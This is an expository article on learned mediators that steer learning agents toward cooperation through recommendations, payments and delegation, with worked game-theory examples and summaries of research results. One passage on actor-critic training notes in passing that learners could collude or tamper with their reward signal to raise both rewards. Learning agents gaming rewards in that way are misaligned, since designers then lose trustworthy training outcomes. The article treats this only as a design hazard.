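# Learned mediators between two learning agents: how a third agent shapes their training, what it can guarantee, and how it can go wrong

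## What a learned mediator is, and the game theory needed to judge one

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that influences a game's outcome without being one of its players. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* uses the word for any interested party that wants to influence the agents in a game it does not control. Brokers and network routers are everyday examples. Theorists have traditionally written the mediator's rule by hand and then proved how rational players would respond. A learned mediator instead gets its rule from training, usually while the players are still learning too.

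The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In each cell below, the first payoff goes to the player choosing the row and the second to the player choosing the column.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
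| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players are learners. Each has a policy, a rule giving the probability of every action in every situation the player can observe. Here there is only one situation, so a policy is just the probability of cooperating, *p* for the row player and *q* for the column player. The row player's expected payoff, averaged over the four cells, is 1 − *p* + 3*q*. Cooperating therefore lowers the cooperator's expected payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

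Policy gradient methods estimate which small change to a policy would raise its expected reward, then make that change. When both players learn this way, every step lowers *p*, because the row player's expected payoff falls by 1 for each unit of *p*, whatever *q* is. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Both drift towards defection and a payoff of 1, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Their two learners began by cooperating a quarter of the time, and after 4,000 episodes the chance that both cooperated was 0.004%. Language models also defect, even though they are not learning during the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas of this kind, whether or not they reason first.

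A mediator is a third agent trained to get the other two to cooperate. How hard this is depends a good deal on the game.

### Three dilemmas

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example of a social dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but each player has some reason not to. In Baumann and colleagues' more exact definition, mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than being the lone cooperator, and more than a coin flip over who exploits whom. Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect. *Greed* means that a lone defector earns more than a player in a cooperating pair, and *fear* means that defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating with one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed.

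| Stag Hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only one is mutual defection. Defecting pays 1 more than cooperating against either action of the other player; game theorists say that it *strictly dominates*. Stag Hunt has two equilibria without randomness, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one player cooperates while the other defects. (Both games have a further equilibrium in which each player tosses a fair coin.)

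So the mediator's task differs from game to game. In Stag Hunt the good outcome is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it. A policy-gradient learner in the table above moves towards cooperation only if its partner already cooperates more than half the time, so two learners that both start below that level end up in the bad equilibrium. In Chicken the players need a way to decide who yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma no equilibrium involves any cooperation, so a mediator has to change the game to produce some.

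### What a mediator can do

Mediators have three main powers: they can send signals, add rewards or fines, and act for players who let them. Some designs combine these.

A signal is a message that reaches a player before it acts. If the message names an action, it is a recommendation. A neural mediator can also send a code, a vector of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance, which is appended to a player's input. The theory of recommendations rests on the correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint recommendations in which each player does best to follow its own recommendation if the others follow theirs. The lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412* illustrate it with a traffic light. A driver who sees STOP knows that the cross traffic sees GO, so the driver does best to stop.

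Chicken works like that crossing. A mediator that picks one player at random to defect, and tells the other to cooperate, gets each of them 2.5 on average. It can raise that average to 8/3, or about 2.67, by choosing with equal chances among three outcomes: both cooperate, only the row player does, or only the column player does. A player told to defect can infer that its partner was told to cooperate, so it earns 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. A player told to cooperate faces a partner who is equally likely to do either, and earns 2 on average whether it obeys or not, so neither player gains by disobeying. If the players tossed separate coins instead, each would earn 2 on average. None of this helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns 1 more whatever a player infers from the message.

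A mediator's second power is to reward or fine the players, in money or its equivalent. A planner is a mediator with only this power. Its payments turn the *original game*, with the players' own payoffs, into a *modified game*, with the payments included. Suppose a planner gives 2 to anyone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player now gets 5 when both cooperate, and a lone cooperator gets 2. A defector still gets 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. This makes cooperation the dominant action, and the planner pays out 4 in every round that both players cooperate.

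Stag Hunt is much cheaper for the planner, which only has to promise 2 to a player who cooperates while its partner defects. Cooperating then earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Once both players cooperate, the planner owes nothing. Tennenholtz gives the general rule in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*: promises can make an outcome dominant at zero cost exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. This excludes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

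A mediator's success also means little until one knows how large its fines or rewards can be. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out that a mediator who sees every action and can levy unlimited fines can trivially enforce any behavior, and that such a mediator has almost no counterpart in real life. Baumann and colleagues similarly observe that an unrestricted planner can eliminate the dilemma by adding to each player's payoff whatever the others earned.

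Delegation, the third power, leaves the payoffs alone. Each player gets an extra option, M, which lets the mediator choose its action. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe a mediator with a published contract: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both; if only one does, it defects for that one. With the payoffs used here, the contract produces this game:

| With delegation | C | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|
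| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. Every payoff in the table comes from the original Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player can now make its cooperation conditional on the other's.

Researchers have tried similar designs. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) trains a mediator that decides only which player moves first. Tewolde and colleagues also test contracts, in which the players agree on payments to one another, with no outside money.

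### One learning process inside another

When both the players and the mediator learn, training has two loops. In the inner loop, the players adjust their policies in response to the rewards they receive, including the mediator's additions. In the outer loop, the mediator adjusts its rule in response to the policies the players have learned.

A planner's usual goal is social welfare, meaning the sum of the players' original payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that sum is 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*. Suppose the planner pays a bonus *b* for cooperating. The formula doesn't include *b*, so the derivative of welfare with respect to *b* is zero when the players' policies are held fixed, and an ordinary policy-gradient method would have no gradient to follow.

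The bonus does appear in what the players learn next. In general, player *i* changes its policy parameters θ*ᵢ* by

Δθ*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ* ∇*ᵢ*(*Vᵢ* + *Vᵢᵖ*),

where η*ᵢ* is the size of its learning step, ∇*ᵢ* is the gradient with respect to its own parameters, *Vᵢ* is its expected payoff in the original game and *Vᵢᵖ* is what it expects from the planner. In the example, the slope that the row player follows is *b* − 1. Below 1 the bonus only slows the slide into defection, and above 1 it reverses it. A planner therefore has to trace a chain from its payment to the players' update, and from there to welfare. Baumann and colleagues do so by taking the planner's gradient through the players' next learning step.

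A mediator with delegated power affects payoffs more directly, since its own actions produce them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) rewards its mediator with the summed payoffs of the players who have committed to it (the paper's term for delegating). The mediator also influences this reward indirectly, because how it treats those players affects whether they commit again.

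Each learner's best strategy keeps changing because the other learners are changing theirs. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi handle this by alternating updates, first the players and then the mediator. They report that letting everyone learn at once usually reached similar solutions, but they tested this only in their leader-selection games, and it may not hold for planners.

Some mediators in this literature have no outer loop. The delegation contract above is a fixed, written table that the players can read and anyone can check. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies mediators that an algorithm computes. In the simplest version, the mediator is given the game and a target equilibrium. A formula sets its payments, with a small bonus for playing the target action and compensation for a player who does so while another player deviates. This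 mediator needs no training, and a proof covers every game that meets the assumptions. The planner of Baumann and colleagues is a small neural network that has to learn its rule from scratch. Training can find rules for games too complicated to solve by hand, but nobody can derive a guarantee by inspecting the weights, so the evidence for a trained mediator is mostly how particular runs went.

### Regret, and where learners end up

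Proofs about learning players need an assumption about how the players learn, and the most common one concerns regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent showed heads in 70 of 100 rounds, the matching player would have won 40 by always showing heads. If it only broke even, its regret is 40, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. When a mediator makes payments, Zhang and colleagues count them in the regret, so their players are no-regret learners in the game with payments included.

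(Matching pennies is also a zero-sum game, meaning that the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A mediator cannot raise social welfare in such a game, because welfare is always zero, and so it needs some other purpose.)

No-regret learners need not settle into a Nash equilibrium. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie and colleagues, 2022) recounts that their play, averaged over time, is sure to approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint recommendations under which no player can gain by deciding, before hearing its own recommendation, to ignore it and play one fixed action.

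That is a weak requirement. Imagine a device for rock-paper-scissors that picks one of the three shapes at random and tells both players to throw it. They always draw. A player who ignores the device and throws rock every time wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest, which is no improvement, so the device is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has heard it too, and can win with paper. The device is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. (The example needs a third action. With two actions each, the two notions coincide.)

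Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, shows that average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if every player meets a more demanding condition, no *internal* regret. Roughly, this means that a player could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. No-regret learning can lead to many different outcomes, so a mediator that wants a particular one must shape the game so that no-regret learners can reach only that outcome. The payments of Zhang and colleagues do this by making the target action dominant.

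### Two questions for every design

A mediator's outcome can outlast the mediator only if it is an equilibrium of the original game, not just of the modified one, so this is the first thing to check. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of both games, so a planner could in principle be removed once the players cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only of the modified game. When Baumann and colleagues switched their planner off, cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt and collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Delegation also depends on the mediator remaining, since delegating is an equilibrium only while there is a mediator to delegate to.

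An equilibrium of the modified game may still be good if someone can keep the modification in place. Ivanov and colleagues worry about cases where nobody can. For example, an engineer can choose any reward for a self-driving car, but not for the person using it. When cooperation depends on replacing a player's interests, anyone whose interests haven't been replaced can exploit it.

The second question is what must be true of the players for the result to hold. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players have low regret and that a bound on it is known. Baumann and colleagues derive their planner's rule for players that follow the gradient of their own reward. The basic form of the planner needs access to the players' parameters, though they also sketch a way to estimate these from behaviour.

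In the delegation table, for example, a player who reads the contract and compares the rows will see that delegating is never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and will delegate. A policy-gradient learner can learn this only from experience. If its partner nearly always defects and delegates one time in a thousand, delegating earns 1.002 on average against 1 for defecting, a difference that a learner estimating payoffs from noisy samples could easily miss.

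## Theorems on signals: what recommendations alone can achieve

A mediator that can only send signals must give advice that the players will want to follow. Game theory provides an exact test for such advice and, for small games, an exact method for finding the best advice that passes it. The methods for training a mediator to give advice rely on the same test.

### The obedience inequalities

Suppose a mediator draws a joint recommendation from a distribution μ and privately tells each player its own part. The players know μ, but each sees only its own recommendation. Let *a* be the action that player *i* hears, *b* the actions that the others hear, and *a*′ any other action open to player *i*. The advice passes the test if, for every player *i* and every pair *a* and *a*′,

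Σ μ(*a*, *b*) [*uᵢ*(*a*, *b*) − *uᵢ*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every possible *b*. The bracket is what player *i* gives up by switching from *a* to *a*′ while the others obey, and μ weights it by how often that case comes up. A distribution that satisfies all of these obedience inequalities is a correlated equilibrium.

The unknowns are the probabilities in μ, one for each cell of the payoff table. The inequalities and social welfare are all linear in these unknowns, so maximising welfare subject to the inequalities is a linear program. Standard software solves such programs quickly, and Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, notes that the time needed is polynomial in the number of cells. Nash equilibria are harder to find because the players randomise separately, which makes the probability of each cell a product of unknowns and the inequalities nonlinear.

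However, each extra player with two actions doubles the number of cells in the table, so a game with 30 such players has more than a billion cells.

### Chicken in full

The mediator described earlier gave each Chicken player an average payoff of 8/3 by recommending three outcomes with equal probability. The inequalities show that no advice can do better. With the payoffs in the Chicken table above, let the mediator recommend (C, C) with probability *p*, each of (C, D) and (D, C) with probability *q*, and (D, D) with probability *r*.

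A player who hears C earns 3*p* + *q* by obeying and 4*p* by defecting (before dividing both by the chance of hearing C), so obeying requires *q* ≥ *p*. A player who hears D earns 4*q* by obeying and 3*q* + *r* by cooperating, so obeying requires *q* ≥ *r*.

Welfare is 6*p* + 10*q*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 5 + *p* − 5*r*, so the mediator should never recommend mutual defection and should recommend mutual cooperation as often as it can. With *r* = 0 and *q* ≥ *p*, it can do so at most a third of the time. The best welfare is therefore 5⅓, against 5 at either pure Nash equilibrium and 4 when both players toss coins. (Unequal probabilities for (C, D) and (D, C) don't help, because *p* can't exceed the smaller of the two.)

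The advice works only if neither player sees the other's recommendation. If the players could see both, each would know when the other was about to cooperate and would then defect. With public advice, the mediator can only choose between Nash equilibria, and welfare is at most 5.

A gain of a third of a point is small, and in games this size the gain can never be very large. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) proves that in games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium is at most 4/3 that of the best Nash equilibrium. The paper also gives a family of Chicken games in which a lone defector earns *x*, its partner earns 1, and two cooperators earn *x* − 1 each. The ratio in these games is 4*x*/(3(*x* + 1)), which approaches 4/3 as *x* grows. The table used here has *x* = 4 and a ratio of 16/15.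 An example based on one by Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, has *x* = 5 and a ratio of 10/9.

Larger games have no such ceiling. A third action for one player, or a third player, is enough to make the ratio as large as one likes. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, give a game with three actions each in which the only Nash equilibrium pays each player about 1/3, while choosing evenly among six of the nine cells pays each about 1/2. (They call this a correlated equilibrium. In fact a player can gain a little by disobeying, half of a small constant ε in the payoffs, so it passes the test only approximately. It does pass the coarse version exactly.)

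The benefit of advice can also change abruptly between similar games. Ashlagi and colleagues study games in which each player picks one facility, such as a road, and a facility's payoff never rises as more players use it. Advice can't improve on the best Nash equilibrium when there are two players, but with three players and two facilities the possible improvement is unbounded.

### Where advice stops working

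In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so no advice to cooperate can satisfy the obedience inequalities. With recommendations alone, welfare stays at 2, while a mediator that could dictate the players' actions would raise it to 6.

Ashlagi and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that the loss from being unable to enforce advice is also unbounded. For example, if the reward for mutual cooperation in the table used here rises from 3 to 1,000 and the temptation to defect rises from 4 to 1,001, enforcement yields 1,000 times the welfare of the best advice. They prove a similar result for three-player games in which no player has a dominant action.

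In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, advice to cooperate satisfies the inequalities, but so does advice to defect. It is also an equilibrium for both players to ignore the mediator and defect. The inequalities guarantee only that obeying is best for a player whose partner obeys, not that learners will come to obey. They may instead learn to ignore the signals.

### Searching for a profitable deviation

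A linear program needs the payoff table. Without the table, a designer can train the mediator against a second learner that searches for advice a player would gain by disobeying.

The idea goes back to Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, which uses linear duality to prove that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) presents a simplified version of the proof for coarse correlated equilibria. One side chooses a distribution over joint actions to minimize the largest gain from deviating, and the other chooses a player and a deviation. The equilibrium exists because the first side can always reduce that gain to zero.

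A game between two learners, an actor and a critic, turns the argument into a training procedure. Each round has four steps:

1. The actor chooses an action for every player.
2. The critic picks a player, sees the action chosen for that player, and proposes a replacement.
3. A fair coin decides whether the original actions or the altered ones go ahead.
4. If the original actions go ahead, the actor earns what the chosen player earns. If the altered ones do, the actor loses what the chosen player earns. The critic always gets the opposite of the actor's reward.

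Averaged over the coin flip, the critic earns half of what the chosen player would gain by switching. In Chicken, suppose the actor always chooses (C, C). The critic picks either player and proposes D. The actor gets 3 on heads and −4 on tails, an average of −1/2, so the critic earns 1/2, which is half the player's gain of 1.

The same calculation gives a bound for approximate equilibria. A distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε on average by using any rule to replace its recommended actions. An actor that plays such a distribution earns at least −ε/2 whatever the critic does. If the distribution is not an ε-correlated equilibrium, the critic's best reply reduces the actor's payoff to −ε/2 or lower. Since an exact correlated equilibrium always exists, the value of the game is zero, and an actor that secures zero has found one.

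Training *n* separate agents to find an equilibrium leaves room for them to collude. The two-player zero-sum game avoids this because one side's gain is always the other's loss. But the rewards have to be exactly opposite in practice, and if the learners can tamper with the reward signal, both can raise their rewards at once. The procedure also requires someone to carry out the altered actions, which at a real crossing would mean sending a car through a red light. A designer might therefore run the full procedure only occasionally, to collect training data, and use the actor's own choices the rest of the time.

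The actor's reward is also the same for every correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, it is zero whether the actor always tells the same player to yield or uses the mixture that maximises welfare.

### A mediator against a deviator

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, add the missing preference. This is a companion to the steering paper described earlier. Its setting is extensive-form games, which players play out as a tree of moves, often without seeing everything that has happened. The mediator maximises an objective such as welfare and pays a penalty for any gain that players could make by disobeying:

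welfare − λ × (sum of the players' gains from their best deviations).

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the mediator is penalised when players could gain by disobeying its advice. In Chicken, the best advice that recommends mutual cooperation with probability *p* above 1/3 gives the mediator 5 + *p* − λ(3*p* − 1). If λ is below 1/3, this expression rises with *p*, so the mediator does best to recommend mutual cooperation every time and accept the penalty. If λ is above 1/3, the penalty outweighs the extra welfare, and the mediator settles at *p* = 1/3, the best correlated equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that every finite game in their framework has a critical multiplier above which the penalised problem has exactly the same solutions as the original problem. This critical multiplier can be very large, and it depends on the scale of the payoffs, so halving the players' payoffs without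 changing the mediator's objective doubles it.

They then turn the penalised problem into a zero-sum game between the mediator and a deviator. A coin toss decides whether there will be a deviation, and if so, a random draw selects the player who may deviate. The deviator learns the result, but the mediator doesn't. Everyone then plays the game obediently, except that the deviator acts for the selected player. The mediator receives twice the welfare plus 2λ times the players' summed payoffs if there is no deviation, and loses 2λ*n* times the selected player's payoff if there is one, where *n* is the number of players.

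In Chicken with λ = 1/2, a mediator that always recommends mutual cooperation receives 18 when nobody deviates and −8 when somebody does, since the deviator defects and earns 4. Its average is 5. The best correlated equilibrium gives it 16 and −5⅓ respectively, an average of 5⅓, so the mediator prefers the equilibrium.

In 23 benchmark games, including versions of poker, Battleship and liar's dice, this learning method was usually faster than a linear program, often by more than a factor of ten. On one Battleship game with 1.4 million nodes, the linear program did not finish computing one type of equilibrium within an hour, while the learning method took about three minutes. The comparison somewhat favours learning, because the reported times are the fastest across the settings that the researchers tried. In these experiments, the method stored a separate value for every decision and used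 no neural networks.

Neural networks had trouble with the multiplier because a large λ makes the rewards in the zero-sum game large too, and deep reinforcement learning is rarely precise enough to detect small differences in welfare next to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second version for deep learning. They fix a target level of welfare and let the deviator choose whether to show that welfare falls short of the target or that some player would gain by disobeying. If the mediator can withstand both challenges, the target is feasible and they raise it. Otherwise they lower it. In Chicken, with welfare between 0 and 6, the search would accept targets of 3, 4.5 and 5.25, reject 5.625, and close in on 5⅓. When the researchers scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, rewards in this version stay between −2 and 2.

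They tested the deep-learning version on auctions with two bidders who have limited budgets. In a two-round auction small enough to solve without neural networks, the two methods agreed to within a small error. The solution gave an item away for free 8% of the time, an unintuitive rule that encourages bidders to spend their budgets earlier. In a larger, four-round auction, the trained mechanism raised about 1.1 in revenue, while no second-price auction they tried raised more than 1.

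An auctioneer has more power than an adviser because it allocates the items and charges for them, so these results are evidence for the training method more than for the power of advice. The larger auction has no exact solution to compare with, and the researchers acknowledge that its figures may be inexact because the deviator is also a trained network. If the deviator is poorly trained, it misses profitable deviations, and the mechanism looks safer than it is.

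### When the players know something the mediator doesn't

Players often have private information, such as a driver's destination or what an item is worth to a bidder. Game theorists call this a player's type. A mediator can ask players for their types, but they may lie. There is also no obvious limit to the kinds of conversation a mediator could try.

The revelation principle narrows the search for a mediator's message system to direct systems, in which players report only their private information, the mediator replies only with recommended actions, and in equilibrium everyone reports truthfully and obeys. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) explain in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that a mediator can use a direct system to achieve any outcome it could achieve with another system of messages. Roger Myerson gave the general result for one-shot games in 1982.

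Suppose that under some complicated scheme, drivers exaggerate how urgent their trips are. A new mediator can ask them for the truth, exaggerate their answers just as they would have, and then apply the old scheme. If a driver could gain by lying to the new mediator, that driver could also have gained by telling the old one a different lie, so the old scheme wasn't in equilibrium.

A designer has to check truthfulness and obedience together, because a player may lie to the mediator and then disobey it. In Chicken, a player might pretend to be cautious so that the mediator tells its partner to cooperate, and then defect. Checking only for lies by obedient players, or only for disobedience by honest ones, could miss this.

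The principle extends to games with several stages under Nash equilibrium, but it partly fails under a stricter standard, sequential equilibrium. That standard also requires sensible behaviour after events that should never happen, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. In an example by Sugaya and Wolitzky, the mediator deters player 1 from deviating by having player 2 ready to punish it. Player 2 will punish only if it believes that player 1 made a particular mistake and also saw a particular signal. But after that mistake, player 1 would misreport to avoid the punishment, so advice to punish doesn't convince player 2. The mediator can solve this with one extra message. With a vanishingly small probability, it gives player 1 a "free pass", a promise that it will almost certainly ignore player 1's report. Player 1 then has no reason to lie, and player 2 can believe that the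 advice rests on an honest report. The stricter standard therefore doesn't shrink the set of achievable outcomes in their example, but a mediator that can only send action names can't reach all of them.

### Why sequential games are harder

The best advice is also harder to compute when a game has several moves. Zhang and Sandholm's *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* starts from the fact that finding the best correlated equilibrium of any of the common kinds is NP-hard in such games. Nobody knows a method for an NP-hard problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and most computer scientists think none exists.

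They trace the difficulty to the mediator's memory. Under those definitions, a mediator advising one player can't use what it has heard from another. If it can remember every message and pass information between players, the best equilibrium takes polynomial time to compute. This holds when players can lie freely, and also when they can prove some of what they report, provided that a player who can pretend to be in a situation can also send every message available to someone really in it.

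How much this memory helps depends on the game and on whether players can lie. The table gives the best welfare that Zhang and Sandholm found in two small games without payments. The games are Sheriff, which is about smuggling and bribery, and a ridesharing game in which drivers compete for customers.

| Mediator | Sheriff | Ridesharing |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers only the player it is advising; players can't lie | 9.08 | 6.01 |
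| Remembers everything; players can stay silent but can't lie | 10.00 | 6.17 |
| Remembers everything; players can lie | 0.82 | 6.17 |

In ridesharing, passing information between drivers helps a little, and the ability to lie does no harm. In Sheriff, lying destroys most of the mediator's value, though payments restore much of it. In a larger Sheriff game, the best equilibrium with lying took 17 minutes to compute, even though it can be found in polynomial time, while one of the NP-hard kinds took under three seconds.

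### Recommending whole policies

All these methods need a description of the game, but the method in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) needs only a simulator. In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect their rewards and the next state, and "Bayesian" means that each player has a private type. Players report their types once, and the mediator gives each a complete policy and then takes no further part.

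The recommendations are public and deterministic, so the mediator does not rely on secrecy. But as the Chicken calculation showed, secrecy raises welfare above 5, so a mediator of this kind gives up that gain in the ordinary version of the game.

The theorem has two conditions. First, no player can gain more than ε₁ on average by misreporting its type and then following whatever policy suits it best, which covers lying and disobedience together. Second, no player can gain more than ε₂ by refusing to report at all. If both conditions hold, then taking part, reporting truthfully and obeying is an approximate equilibrium for all players, with an error of at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. The theorem follows directly from the definitions, so the hard part is satisfying its conditions.

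During training, Guresti and colleagues replace the strict conditions with penalties. One network recommends policies, and others estimate how much each player could gain by lying, disobeying or staying out. The loss increases as welfare falls and as these gains grow. A solution to the penalised problem may not keep the gains within an ε chosen beforehand, so they measure the remaining gains after training.

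They compared their mediators with standard algorithms trained only to maximise total reward. In repeated versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt with private types, the standard algorithms achieved somewhat higher welfare, but players had more to gain by deviating from their recommendations, several times more in Chicken. This is unsurprising, since the standard algorithms weren't trained to discourage deviation. In a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers and in congestion games with 10, players again had less to gain by deviating from the new mediators' recommendations, and welfare was sometimes higher too. The researchers suspect that welfare rose because searching for deviations made the training explore more, but they haven't tested this. The gains from deviating were measured exactly only in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In the other games, a learning algorithm had to find the deviations, and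 it may have missed some.

The mediator discourages players from staying out by teaching the others to punish anyone who does. Punishing may hurt the punishers, and the method doesn't check whether they would want to do it. Sequential equilibrium rules out threats that players wouldn't want to carry out. Guresti and colleagues reply that the policies would be in code that players can't easily change during play. That is plausible for a car's software, but much less so for players that keep learning.

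### What an approximately trained mediator keeps

Training never reaches the exact solution, so a usable guarantee has to allow for error. Zhang and colleagues prove one for their mediator's average strategy over *T* rounds of training. Let *R* be the combined regret of the mediator and the deviator, divided by *T*. If the players obey, the objective falls short of the best equilibrium by at most *R*. The most that any player can gain by disobeying is at most

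(range of the objective + *R*) / λ.

In Chicken, welfare ranges over 6 points. With λ = 60 and *R* = 0.3, obedient players would have a combined welfare of at least 5.03, and neither could gain more than 0.105 by disobeying. A larger λ reduces the possible gain from disobeying, but it also enlarges the rewards, which increases the regret. Balancing the two effects gives an error that shrinks like *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. A refined algorithm improves the rate to *T*^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof relies on algorithms with known regret bounds, which deep reinforcement learning generally lacks. Ivanov and colleagues train their mediator with a similar penalty but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, have no theoretical guarantee.

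Even a small temptation to disobey matters if the players are learners. Suppose that training in Chicken overshoots slightly and the mediator recommends mutual cooperation with probability 0.34 and each of the unequal outcomes with probability 0.33. A player who hears C now earns about 0.015 more by defecting. Obeying the mediator is still a very good approximate equilibrium by the usual standard, but a learner with enough experience will find the difference and start to defect whatever it hears. Its partner's best reply is then always to cooperate, and welfare falls to 5. A margin of safety lowers welfare only slightly here. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.35, a player who hears C earns about 0.08 more by obeying, and welfare is still 5.3.

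None of these guarantees covers players who are all learning at once. In the mediator's training, only one player can deviate at a time, and the rest are assumed to obey. Borowski and colleagues prove a theorem about learning players, but it applies to a prescribed learning rule. In every round, all the players see the same random number between 0 and 1, and each learns which action to take for which range of numbers. A contented player occasionally experiments and keeps what works better, while a discontented one experiments much more. If the players' payoffs are sufficiently interdependent, the players in the long run spend most of their time at the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

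This is slow, because each phase lasts more than 100,000 rounds with two players and a payoff tolerance of 0.1. It also depends on what contented players try. In Chicken, three equal ranges of the random number could represent the three outcomes in the best mixture. Both players see the number, so either could gain by defecting in the range where both are supposed to cooperate and following the plan in the other two. A contented player never tries this, because the algorithm lets it experiment only with playing the same action in every round.

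## Theorems on payments and delegation: what stronger powers add

A mediator that can pay as well as advise can bring learners to the good outcome in Stag Hunt, at an average cost that shrinks towards zero. Payments also work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the mediator has to keep making them. Delegation removes most of this ongoing cost.

### The price of a promise

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a mediator that can promise payments but can't levy fines, forbid actions or change the rules. It must be able to see what the players do, and they must believe it will pay. The only assumption about the players' reasoning is that they never use a dominated strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

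Their opening example has two players, each choosing between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast one gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The mediator wants the players to choose different providers, so it promises player 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and player 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other player does, player 1 now does best on the fast provider and player 2 does best on the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the mediator pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

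The *k* in the title is the most that the mediator might have to pay once the players respond to its promises. For a single target outcome *z*, the lowest possible price is

*k*(*z*) = Σ*ᵢ* max [*uᵢ*(*a*, *z*₋*ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*z*)],

where the maximum runs over player *i*'s actions *a*, and *z*₋*ᵢ* is what the others do at the target. In words, the price is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. The mediator has to match those gains because it pays them when everyone complies. Its promises for all other situations can be as generous as it likes, since those situations don't arise. At a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so the price is zero.

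In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used here, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so inducing mutual cooperation costs 2 a round. The planner described earlier paid each cooperator a flat bonus of 2, so it spent 4 a round when both cooperated. In Chicken, inducing mutual cooperation also costs 2, but inducing either outcome in which one player yields costs nothing.

The price of a single outcome is easy to calculate. If the mediator will accept any outcome from a set, it also has to choose which ones to leave open. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, even with two players. *Game Implementation* (2022) adds that nobody has published a proof that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The payments can be arbitrary real numbers, and it isn't clear that they always have a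 short description.

Private information can make a target unreachable however much the mediator promises to pay. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player knows which of two games it is in, but the mediator sees only whether the player chooses U or D. The mediator wants U in one game and D in the other. To get U in the first, it has to promise at least 7 more for U than for D. To get D in the second, it has to promise at least 1 more for D than for U, so no single set of promises works for both games.

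### From rational players to learners

The same promises affect a learner through its regret, even though it doesn't reason about dominated strategies. In Stag Hunt, for example, the promise described earlier gives 2 to a player who cooperates while its partner defects. With that promise, cooperating gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than defecting, whatever the partner does.

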